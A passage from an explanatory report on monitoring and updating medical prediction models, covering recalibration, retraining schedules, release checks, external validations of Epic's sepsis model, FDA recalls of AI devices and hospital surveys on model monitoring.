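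The same study shows that a correction applied to the whole population can help some groups more than others. Recalibrating a model that predicts pneumonia improved its calibration more for men than for women, who had about 9% of the operations. In later years, the calibration gap between the sexes was larger than it would have been without recalibration.

### Matching scores after a scanner change

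A new scanner can raise or lower all of a model's scores even though the patients are the same. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, correct this without any diagnoses:

1. Collect the model's scores for images from the new scanner and for reference images from a familiar one.
2. Find the rank of each new score, such as "higher than 90% of scores from the new scanner".
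3. Replace it with the reference score that has the same rank.

They tested this on a breast cancer model, with a threshold chosen so that sensitivity and specificity were equal on the familiar scanner. They measured performance with Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

| New images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
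| Breast scanner B | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Breast scanner C | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| Breast scanner D | 0.644 | 0.640 |
| Tissue images, first new hospital | 0.868 | 0.864 |
| Tissue images, second new hospital | 0.859 | 0.863 |

The index improved greatly on one scanner. Elsewhere it hardly changed, and the correction mainly restored the intended balance between missed cancers and false alarms. A sample of 250 patients from the new scanner, which a busy screening centre could collect in days, was enough for good results. Several of the researchers were affiliated with Kheiron Medical Technologies, which developed AI for breast screening.

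The method assumes that the disease is about as common among the new patients as among the reference patients. Suppose a hospital moved a model from a ward where 13.5% of patients set off an alarm to a screening programme where 1% of people are ill. The correction would force the alarm rate back to 13.5%, so at least 12 of every 13 alarms would be false. Roschewitz and colleagues warn against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear, and suggest waiting a few days so that someone can look for other causes.

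The method also reacts with a delay. In a simulated update to a scanner's software, the method used scores from the previous two weeks, so in the first week after the update it was still matching scores from the old software.

### Recalibrate or retrain?

Retraining can repair more kinds of failure than recalibration can, but it has to estimate many more numbers from the new data. Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019), in *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, developed a test that chooses the simplest update the data justify. In simulations, it generally made these choices:

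- No update when nothing had changed.
- No update or a modest recalibration when the mix of patients had changed.
- A new intercept when the outcome had become more or less common.
- Retraining when the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed.

On real hospital data, small samples sometimes led the test to choose a simpler update than later results justified.

Updating a model only when monitoring shows a need can work better than updating it every year. Researchers compared the two approaches for a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure, using 90,295 procedures at US veterans' hospitals. Without updates, only 75 injuries occurred for every 100 that the model predicted. With five annual retrainings, the figure was 94. With one retraining and two recalibrations, each prompted by monitoring, it was 101. The errors mattered because officials could use the predictions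 to judge hospitals. The model without updates made most of the 18 regions look better than expected, whereas both updated models showed that two regions were doing increasingly badly.

In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) measured how much new data each kind of update needs. They built a score from American students' answers to 14 questions in 2015, applied it to four later surveys, and then updated it with samples of different sizes, 50 times for each survey. The table shows how often each method achieved close calibration with 1,000 new students.

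| Survey | Reported attempts per 100 predicted, no update | New intercept | New intercept and slope | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 83 | 88% | 84% | 22% |
| 2019 | 92 | 80% | 76% | 54% |
| 2021 | 102 | 84% | 72% | 68% |
| 2023 | 90 | 76% | 66% | 70% |

Retraining on only 250 students lowered the AUC by about 0.04, because a typical sample contained only 19 to 27 students who reported an attempt. With 2,000 students, fitting a new intercept calibrated the model closely at least 92% of the time.

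Two features of this comparison favour recalibration. The score still ranked students as well as it had in 2015, so retraining had little to repair. Ma and colleagues also retrained on the new sample alone, whereas a developer could have combined it with the data from the 12,567 students in 2015. Even so, *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* also found that full retraining never beat recalibration and often needed far more data to perform about as well.

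Both methods can make a good model worse. In 2021 the original score was already well calibrated, and small updates mostly added noise. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* reports the same problem in a simulation with a constant event rate, where every updating method gave worse calibration than not updating the model.

### How often to retrain

Frequent retraining is more useful when conditions change quickly and outcomes arrive soon. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, used records of 409,307 visits to a children's hospital in Perth, Australia. Their model estimates how many emergency patients will need a bed each day, a number that averaged about 38. They simulated five years of use under ten retraining schedules, eight of which appear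 here.

| Retraining | Average daily error, in beds | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.6 | 0.843 |
| Monthly | 2.7 | 0.844 |
| Every three months | 3.7 | 0.842 |
| Every six months | 3.5 | 0.840 |
| Yearly | 4.1 | 0.837 |
| Every two years | 3.9 | 0.831 |
| Every three years | 5.9 | 0.843 |
| Never | 7.7 | 0.822 |

By 2024, the model without retraining was wrong by 10.6 beds a day, compared with 1.8 for the model retrained weekly. The errors do not rise steadily, probably because some schedules happen to have better-timed retraining dates than others. Retraining shortly before a sudden change helps much less than retraining shortly after it.

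Williams and colleagues recommend retraining at least monthly, since the monthly schedule was not significantly worse than the weekly one. Each retraining would take only about five minutes on four GPUs, but checking 52 new versions a year would take much more work than checking 12.

The study did not test recalibration. The untouched model's main fault was that it increasingly predicted too few admissions, and a new intercept might have partly corrected this. The monthly schedule also depends on hospitals learning within days whether a child was admitted, whereas the outcomes for a model that predicts cancer may not be known for years.

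### How retraining can do harm

Retraining can erase abilities a model already had, a problem often called *catastrophic forgetting*. Training changes the model's weights to reduce errors on the examples it receives, which can worsen its performance under conditions missing from those examples. Suppose a simple model estimates a tumour's size as w times a brightness reading. Images from an old scanner need w = 2, and images from a new one need w = 1. If developers retrain the model only on new images, w moves from 2 to 1, and its estimates from old-scanner images become half the correct size.

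A larger network could learn both rules, but only if its training data included cases from the old scanner. Developers can therefore mix old cases with new ones. Mixing helps less after a concept shift, because the old cases reflect a relation that no longer holds.

A model can also distort the data used to retrain it. In the earlier sepsis example, treatment reduced the cases of shock among 100 flagged patients from 60 to 30. If developers retrain the model on those records without information about the treatment, it will estimate a 30% risk for similar patients. With an alarm threshold of 40%, the alerts stop, doctors no longer treat these patients early, and 60 in every 100 go into shock. Retraining again on the new records would bring the alerts back, and the cycle could repeat.

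The hospital could lower the threshold to 30% to keep finding these patients. But patients whose risk really is 30% without treatment would then set off alarms too, which would lower specificity.

*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) simulated such effects with data on 130,000 intensive-care admissions in two health systems. HealthDay (2023) reports that a model predicting deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after retraining. The study also simulated introducing one model after another and using two at the same time, since one model's alerts can change the outcomes another predicts. No way of updating the models worked in every situation. In a real hospital, the damage would depend on how often doctors act on the alerts and how well the treatment works.

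In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems track which patients a model's predictions have affected. Developers could then account for the resulting treatment when they retrain the model, provided that enough high-risk patients did not receive it.

### When a model needs a new design

Retraining a model on the same inputs can't recover information those inputs lack. A model built before COVID-19 vaccines existed may need vaccination status as a new input. *Learning from drops*, a review of AI for cancer blood tests, calls adding new inputs "model extension".

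Sometimes the definition of what a model predicts changes. Fosset and colleagues give the example of sepsis, which international guidelines redefined around organ failure in 2016. A model trained on the old definition was predicting something that doctors no longer called sepsis. Developers had to relabel past cases before they could retrain it.

A new design can introduce new faults, and the old version's safety record is weak evidence that the new one is safe. In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device may also need to submit a new application if the device's approved change control plan does not cover the redesign.

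### Checks before release

A *regression test* runs the old and new versions on the same fixed cases to find anything that has got worse. The total score is not enough to show this, because corrected errors can offset new ones. Suppose the new version corrects 30 of the old version's errors in 1,000 cases but makes 20 new ones. Accuracy rises by one percentage point. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five, so the improvement may be luck. Testers should also examine the 20 new errors in case they have a common cause.

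The test cases should include past failures, fresh examples of the latest one and every condition in which the system will operate.

*Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability of an explainable MALDI-TOF MS machine-learning model* sets a rule for releasing new versions of a model that detects antibiotic-resistant bacteria. A retrained version must have at least as high an AUC as the current one on recent cases held back from training. This prevents releasing a version that is worse at ranking recent samples. But AUC doesn't depend on the threshold used to classify a sample as resistant, so a version could pass and still miss more resistant infections in use. Testing only on recent cases also can't show whether the new version has become worse on older ones.

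In *silent running*, the new version processes live cases beside the old one, but nobody sees or acts on its outputs. Yousef and colleagues explain that this can test accuracy on incoming cases, speed, reliability and compatibility with the hospital's data. It can't show whether the new version saves time or improves doctors' decisions. In driving, if the silent version would have braked and the car did not, the recording also can't show what would have happened after braking.

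Seven days of silent running may include too few ill patients to detect a fall in sensitivity. A hospital with 100 patients a day would see 700 in that time. If 10% were ill, the 70 ill patients would be just enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, by the calculation used earlier for audits. If 1% were ill, there would be only seven.

The hospital can save work by confirming diagnoses only where the two versions disagree. When both give the same yes-or-no answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so those cases can't show which version is better. If the versions disagree about 5% of the 700 patients, doctors need to check only 35. Checking only those 35 compares the versions but doesn't measure how accurate either one is.

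### Staged release and reversal

In a staged release, a developer gives the new version a small share of cases and increases the share if no problems appear. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a day and an update causes serious harm in one case in 1,000. A full release would harm about ten people on the first day. If the update handled only 1% of cases, it would harm about one person every ten days, and the developer would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful case within 30 days. The slower release exposes fewer people to a bad update, but if the update corrects a danger, it leaves most people exposed to that danger for longer.

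The stages of a release must include the conditions the correction is meant to handle. A correction for driving in snow could pass every stage if they all took place in summer. Assigning cases at random to the old and new versions makes the comparison fair, whereas releasing the new version first at the best-equipped hospital may make it look better than it is. Fosset and colleagues suggest a *stepped-wedge trial* when a model's declining performance may have affected patients. Hospitals adopt the corrected model one after another, in random order, so that the release also provides evidence about patients' outcomes.

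Developers should decide in advance which results will make them reverse the release, because afterwards they may be tempted to explain bad results away. Suppose the old version made one serious error per 1,000 cases, and the developer decides to reverse the release if the new version makes four or more in its first 1,000. If the new version is equally safe, the chance of an unnecessary reversal is about 2%. If it makes serious errors five times as often, the chance of a reversal is 73%. Lowering the threshold to three errors would raise that chance to 88%, but would also raise the chance of an unnecessary reversal to 8%.

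A limit set too close to normal performance causes frequent false alarms. The developers of the model for resistant bacteria planned to retrain it immediately if it crossed any of several limits, including sensitivity below 55% or specificity below 90%. They set these limits at about the level the model had recently achieved. Even if nothing changed, chance alone could put each measure below its limit about half the time, leading to a lot of needless retraining.

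Ma and colleagues advise setting the limits according to the decisions that depend on the model. Statistical significance alone is a poor guide, because a test with a large enough sample can detect an error too small to matter.

Reversing an update also requires a safe version to return to. If the update was meant to correct a dangerous fault, the previous version still has that fault, so the developer may have to restrict or stop the system instead of restoring that version.

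## Studies of medical AI in use

In a working hospital, the patients, staff, software and record-keeping can all change at once, and doctors react to the model's output. Studies of models in use can therefore find failures that no experimenter thought to create, and they measure how common those failures are among real patients. They are much worse than experiments at showing why a model failed, because in an experiment researchers choose what to change.

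### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems supplies electronic health records to more than half of American hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, using a weighted sum of facts from the record. Epic had developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

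Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, a threshold within the range Epic recommended.

| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
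|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so a doctor who checked every flagged patient once would examine about eight to find one with sepsis.

Even the correct alerts were often unnecessary. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 660 received antibiotics in time, so an alert could have sped up treatment only for the other 183, or one patient for every 38 alerts. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed also received antibiotics in time. About 680 patients therefore had neither an alert nor timely treatment, and the model flagged only about a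 fifth of the patients whose treatment was late.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said the researchers had used a "hypothetical" configuration and skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It argued that a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher threshold would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Epic also said the model would probably have identified the 183 patients. According to MedCity News (2021), it cited a preprint in which researchers at University of Colorado Health found the model more accurate than their existing warning score.

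Epic is right that hospitals need different thresholds, but this doesn't explain the low AUC, which covers all thresholds. A higher threshold would also have missed at least as many cases. Both sides accept the figure of 183 but disagree about whether finding these patients justifies 38 alerts for each one. The data can't settle this, because nobody knows how many of the 183 would have received treatment sooner. The Colorado and Michigan results are compatible, since a model can perform better than a weak alternative and still perform poorly.

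Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, gives a better explanation of the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing records and dated onset to when a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model that uses doctors' orders as inputs can do well on such a test by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition of sepsis closer to that of federal agencies and removed alerts that came after a doctor had intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition.

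Both the hospital and the definition of a correct answer had changed, so the fall in AUC to 0.63 does not measure distribution shift alone. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to score the same patients under both definitions.

Later tests support Singh's explanation. In 2024, researchers at the same university found that the model did no better than a coin toss when limited to data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested the model in two county emergency departments. They concluded that its sensitivity was too low to be meaningful and that random alerts would have had similar specificity. High specificity is easy to achieve when alerts are rare,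 since flagging 5% of patients at random gives a specificity of about 95%.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) notes that the original model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across external tests. The model could therefore match Epic's best figure in at least one setting, but a hospital could learn little from that figure about how well the model would work on its own patients.

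### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which combines many decision trees. Each hospital can tune it on data from its own past patients. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Each system had tuned the updated model before switching to it, and the study covered visits from the switch onward. For each system, the researchers found the threshold at which the model flagged 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed.

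| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that flags 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case that began within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

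The new version did better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Its AUC then ranged from 0.80 to 0.90, and its correct warnings typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the doctor's first order.

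The thresholds show why each hospital has to test the model itself. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would flag fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases, and Emory's staff could not determine the exact percentage.

The last row of the table concerns patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour but had no blood count yet. The researchers left them out because the model can't give a reliable score in that hour without one. If we classify these patients as missed cases, the sensitivity at Michigan drops from 60% to 42%.

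Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is easier to predict when it begins outside the hospital. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. But the Michigan and Oregon hospitals are also specialist centres with more complex patients, and four sites are too few to separate these explanations.

The comparison may slightly favour the new version because doctors could see its alerts, while the old version ran silently. The researchers counted a case as sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could cause its own prediction to be counted as correct. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small. The definition also leaves out patients with sepsis whom doctors never treated, who most need a warning. The study did not measure whether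 the new model saved lives.

### Scoring patients or scoring alerts

Tuttle and colleagues tested the new version, without local tuning, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The model ran silently, so it could not influence doctors. Its AUC was 0.86 when the researchers judged it once per stay, but only 0.62 when they judged its predictions hour by hour.

The usual method counts a patient with sepsis as detected if the score was high enough at any point in the eight hours before onset, and it ignores any false alarms earlier in that patient's stay. For patients without sepsis, it uses the highest score of the whole stay, but half of these stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. Half of the patients with sepsis stayed for almost seven days or longer.

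In the hour-by-hour method, the researchers took each patient's highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They calculated a separate AUC for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, so the model could not raise its average by giving higher scores soon after arrival, when sepsis most often begins. At a threshold of 25, the model produced 24 false alarms for every correct one, compared with six by the usual method.

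Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for several hours after each one. When researchers simulated this with an eight-hour pause, the average AUC fell to 0.53, close to random guessing, because an early false alarm could silence a later correct one. A hospital's alert settings can therefore affect performance as much as the model does.

Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions and got much better results, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Local tuning may explain some of the difference, and the two teams also counted differently. The score per stay is useful for deciding whom to put on a watch list, but the hourly results are closer to what a nurse who has to answer every alert will experience.

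### Following models for years

The Veterans Health Administration scores more than five million patients on their risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, calculated this score with the same formula for every December from 2016 to 2020. The AUC stayed stable. But among patients in the top tenth, whom the agency treats as high-risk, the share who were hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,300 more false alarms in 2020 than in 2016.

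The score is a ranking, so it flags a tenth of patients however many are going to fall ill. Over the same period, the share of all patients who went to hospital or died fell from 3.76% to 2.97%. In the first year, the top tenth contained 48.4% of them. Had that figure stayed the same, the share of correct flags in the last year would have been

0.484 × 2.97% / 10% = 14.4%,

which is almost exactly what happened. The model still ranked patients about as well as before, and nearly all of the decline came from the outcome becoming rarer.

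It is harder to say why the outcome became rarer. Kolla and colleagues link the drift to the pandemic, when many people stayed away from hospitals, but something else probably contributed. The share of flags that were correct fell from 18.4% for the scores of December 2018 to 15.7% for December 2019 and 14.3% for December 2020. About two-thirds of that fall had happened by the December 2019 scores, and the 90 days after those scores ended in March 2020, when the pandemic was only beginning to disrupt American hospitals.

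The researchers also looked for a cause among the model's inputs and found 19 that had changed noticeably, including office visits, hospital stays and laboratory results. When they rebuilt the model from the 2016 data without the suspect inputs, the drift was no smaller. This ruled out those inputs as the explanation, and the researchers did not find another.

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds during that time. The calibration slope in the table is b in the recalibration formula given earlier. A slope below 1 means the model's predictions have become too extreme.

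| System | AUC before release | AUC after month six | Slope before release | Slope after month six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Risk estimates from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

Calibration usually failed first. In the ward system's first six months of use, its calibration slope dropped to 0.88 while its AUC fell by only 0.01, so anyone monitoring only the AUC would have noticed the problem late.

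The loss of calibration was associated with missing and delayed inputs, such as laboratory results that were not ready when the model ran, and had little association with changes in patients' demographics. This helps with monitoring because a hospital can count missing inputs immediately. It doesn't prove that the missing inputs caused the decline, since a ward that becomes busier may both record data late and treat different patients. Researchers could test the explanation experimentally by deleting the same inputs from old records and running the model again.

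Experiments can change one thing at a time, as when DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers on two X-rays. Researchers who use hospital records cannot observe 2020 without the pandemic, so they have to compare years or hospitals that differ in many ways.

*Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, a 2026 study of a model that predicts deaths after surgery, found only a modest fall in AUC once the model was in use. The fall is hard to interpret because the developers built the model on both inpatients and outpatients but tested it in use only on inpatients.

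### Recalls of AI medical devices

Few models get this much outside scrutiny. Recall records cover far more products, but in much less detail. Two papers use these records to study AI devices authorised by the FDA: *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

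| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
| Data up to | November 2024 | August 2024 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Recalls counted | 182 | One per device |
| Timing | 43% of recalls within a year of clearance | Half of the recalled devices within about 15 months |
| Devices compared | No reported clinical validation against some | Missing information about clinical studies against a reported study |
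| Association with recall | Odds ratio 2.8 (1.6 to 4.7) | Hazard ratio 1.39 (0.84 to 3.52) |

Lee and colleagues counted a recall once for every device it covered, and a device could have several recalls, so 60 devices accounted for 182 events. A few devices with many early recalls can therefore raise the 43% considerably. Only 3.4% of all devices had a first recall within a year.

The number of recalled devices differs partly because Lee and colleagues used a longer list and later data. Ren and colleagues took their recall figures from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025). The teams may also have matched devices to recall records differently.

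The two results on clinical testing are more similar than they appear. In Ren and colleagues' raw data, companies recalled 7.8% of devices with no clinical study, 7.2% of those with missing information and 2.6% of those with a study. The odds of recall were therefore about 3.2 times as high without a study as with one, close to the 2.8 times that Lee and colleagues found.

The figure of 1.39 is lower because of how Ren and colleagues analysed the data. It applies only to devices with missing information, and comes from a statistical model with more than 30 factors that pulls weak associations towards 1 (no association). The model also adjusts for problems reported after release. If poor testing lets through a fault that leads to complaints and then a recall, adjusting for the complaints removes part of the effect of poor testing. The interval of 0.84 to 3.52 includes 1, so the adjusted result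 is compatible with no association. Ren and colleagues still treat it as a sign of higher risk, because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1.

Neither study shows that clinical testing prevents recalls, since tested and untested devices may differ in other ways. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but 2.1% of software-only devices. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to release products too early. These companies' products may also have more users, and so more people who could notice a fault.

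In *PROACTIVE-AI*, a tool that predicts recalls, the number of patients in a device's clinical trials influenced predictions more than any other factor. This is not independent confirmation, because its developers built the tool on Lee and colleagues' dataset.

Recalls are also a poor measure of robustness. In Lee and colleagues' data, 27 of the 182 recalls concerned physical or biochemical hazards, and 44 concerned devices that worked slowly or stopped working. The other large group, 109 diagnostic or measurement errors, could include models that failed on new kinds of patient, but also broken sensors and ordinary programming mistakes. The data also exclude software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so they miss cases where a company retrained a failing model without calling it a recall.

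A low recall rate can therefore mean that few devices have serious faults or that few people check for them. The rate would be 5% if 5% of devices had a serious fault and their makers found and recalled every one, but also if 20% had a serious fault and the makers found and recalled a quarter of them. People have had even less time to find faults in newer devices, of which there are many. The FDA had authorised more than 1,451 AI devices by the end of 2025, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026).

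## Surveys and interviews: what organisations do

A fault in an AI device leads to a recall only if somebody finds it. Most of the evidence on who looks for such faults comes from American hospitals. The American Hospital Association (AHA), with federal funding, surveys them every year about their information technology.

### Where the 58% comes from

In 2024, 58.1% of hospitals monitored their predictive AI after implementation, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which calculated the figure from the AHA's data. This is the most quoted result, and Conteh and colleagues repeat it as evidence of "systemic failures".

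A federal report by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, describes the survey. Between April and September 2024, the AHA invited the chief executive of every US hospital to take part. It asked for answers from the person who knew most about the hospital's IT, typically the chief information officer. Among general hospitals outside the federal system, 2,253 (51%) responded. The 58% applies only to the 1,587 that used predictive AI within their electronic health records. Since about 71% of hospitals did so, that is roughly 41% of all hospitals.

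The AHA asked each hospital what share of its predictive models it had evaluated on its own data for accuracy, for bias, and for "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring".

| Share of models evaluated, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | After implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or most | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Some or few | 11% | 17% | 20% |
| Don't know | 15% | 21% | 18% |
| None (the remainder) | 3% | 5% | 3% |

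About half of the hospitals in that 42% monitored some of their models, and most of the rest didn't know. Only about 3% said they monitored none.

The 58% figure also does not show how well hospitals monitored their models. The AHA did not define monitoring or ask how often hospitals did it, what they measured, or what result would raise an alarm. A hospital that updated a control chart after every patient and one that checked each model once, a month after launch, could both answer "all models". Conteh and colleagues add that most of the hospitals that monitored lacked continuous drift detection, but the survey can't support this because the AHA did not ask about it.

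The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) changed the wording of its monitoring question to monitoring "of accuracy, bias or impact" and added the same question about generative AI. The new wording makes clearer what to monitor, but a hospital that checks only once still counts as monitoring.

### Other figures from the same survey

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey and found that 53.3% of hospitals monitored most or all of their models. Its sample of 1,752 hospitals included some that used predictive models only outside their electronic records, which probably explains much of the difference.

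They also found that 46.7% of these hospitals carried out all three kinds of evaluation and 32.6% carried out none. They counted an evaluation only if the hospital applied it to most or all of its models, so the 32.6% includes hospitals that had checked only a few.

An earlier analysis by Nong and colleagues (2025) used the 2023 survey, which had a 58% response rate. The University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases* reports that about 65% of 2,425 hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. The 61% is close to Chang and colleagues' figure of 63% for hospitals that checked all or most of their models in 2023, and far below the 80% that checked at least a few. The 2023 form had no question about monitoring after implementation, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 58% for monitoring.

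Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that evaluated most or all of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71%, and the share that did so for bias rose from 44% to 57%. The share that evaluated any models hardly changed, so the increases came mainly from hospitals that already tested some of their models and began testing more.

Monitoring also varied widely between hospitals. In 2024, 62% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems monitored most or all of their models, compared with 38% of independent hospitals. The figure was 81% among for-profit hospitals and 48% among government hospitals. Some of these differences may be less informative than they look, because if a chain decides centrally how to answer, one office's view of its monitoring can be counted as responses from dozens of hospitals.

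Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that in 2023, hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risks were more likely to evaluate models locally than those that used them for outpatient follow-up or billing. The researchers suggest that hospitals may wrongly regard administrative models as low-risk. A model that decides which outpatients get a follow-up call, for example, can harm the patients it misses.

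### Who is accountable

Hospitals in the 2024 survey also reported who was accountable for evaluating models, and they could choose several answers. Two-thirds named a committee or task force for predictive AI, 60% named department leaders, 55% a senior executive and 41% IT staff. Only 3% named nobody, and 74% named more than one person or group.

Interviews give a less reassuring picture. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 experts for 30 to 60 minutes each. Ten worked in clinical informatics and five in law, ethics or policy; three were computer scientists and three were clinicians. The researchers found them through personal contacts, academic websites and referrals, so there is no response rate.

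Nearly all participants knew that models deteriorate, and most could describe a failure, but people had usually found these failures by chance. One participant had worked at an institution where a laboratory system produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. That was an ordinary IT fault, but any model that used those results would have received wrong inputs. The researchers found no well-established monitoring programme, even at large academic hospitals.

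By a "responsibility vacuum", Owens and colleagues mean that many professions help to introduce a model but none takes on its maintenance. They give several reasons why monitoring goes undone:

- Hospitals reward new projects more than maintenance, and fear being "left behind" by competitors.
- Machine-learning researchers may not see monitoring as their job, and participants thought IT departments were too busy keeping older software running.
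- Doctors are supposed to catch errors, but often lack the time and expertise. One participant compared this to sending every player except the goalkeeper off the pitch.
- Each nurse or doctor may see only one or two failures in a particular group of patients, so nobody recognises the pattern.
- Junior engineers learn how the models work and then leave for better-paid jobs.

Owens and colleagues also argue that hospitals benefit from "strategic ignorance", because they may avoid liability for harms they never knew about. The interviews support this reason less well than the others. The quoted participants talk about competition, workload and pay, and the argument about liability comes mostly from earlier sociological research. A hospital that can't afford to monitor its models and one that prefers not to know would look much the same in these interviews. The sample also had no category for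 hospital IT staff, so most of the evidence about how busy they are comes from other people.

The survey and interview findings can be reconciled. A chief medical informatics officer told the researchers that nobody at the hospital had monitored anything about five years earlier, and that its first rule was to check each model at least once a year. With that rule in place, the hospital could truthfully have told the AHA that it monitored all its models. A hospital can also name four accountable groups, as about a quarter did, and still have nobody who would notice a model failing on an ordinary day. The AHA asked who was accountable for evaluating models, not who had the authority to switch one off.

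One participant proposed copying the rules for hospital laboratories. American laboratories must check tests locally even when the FDA has approved them, and each must appoint a director who is responsible for that work. The director can delegate tasks but still answers to inspectors for them.

### A policy, a test and a change

Surveys of AI governance often ask whether an organisation has a policy, but an organisation that has one may not run the tests it requires or correct the problems those tests reveal.

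| Step | Who answered | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Has any AI governance process | Health-system finance chiefs, 2025 | 70% |
| Has enforced policies on model inventories, lineage and sign-offs | Hospital leaders, late 2025 | 29% |
| Checks most or all predictive models after implementation | Hospitals that use such models, 2024 | 58% |
| Has changed a model because of a check | AHA did not ask | Unknown |

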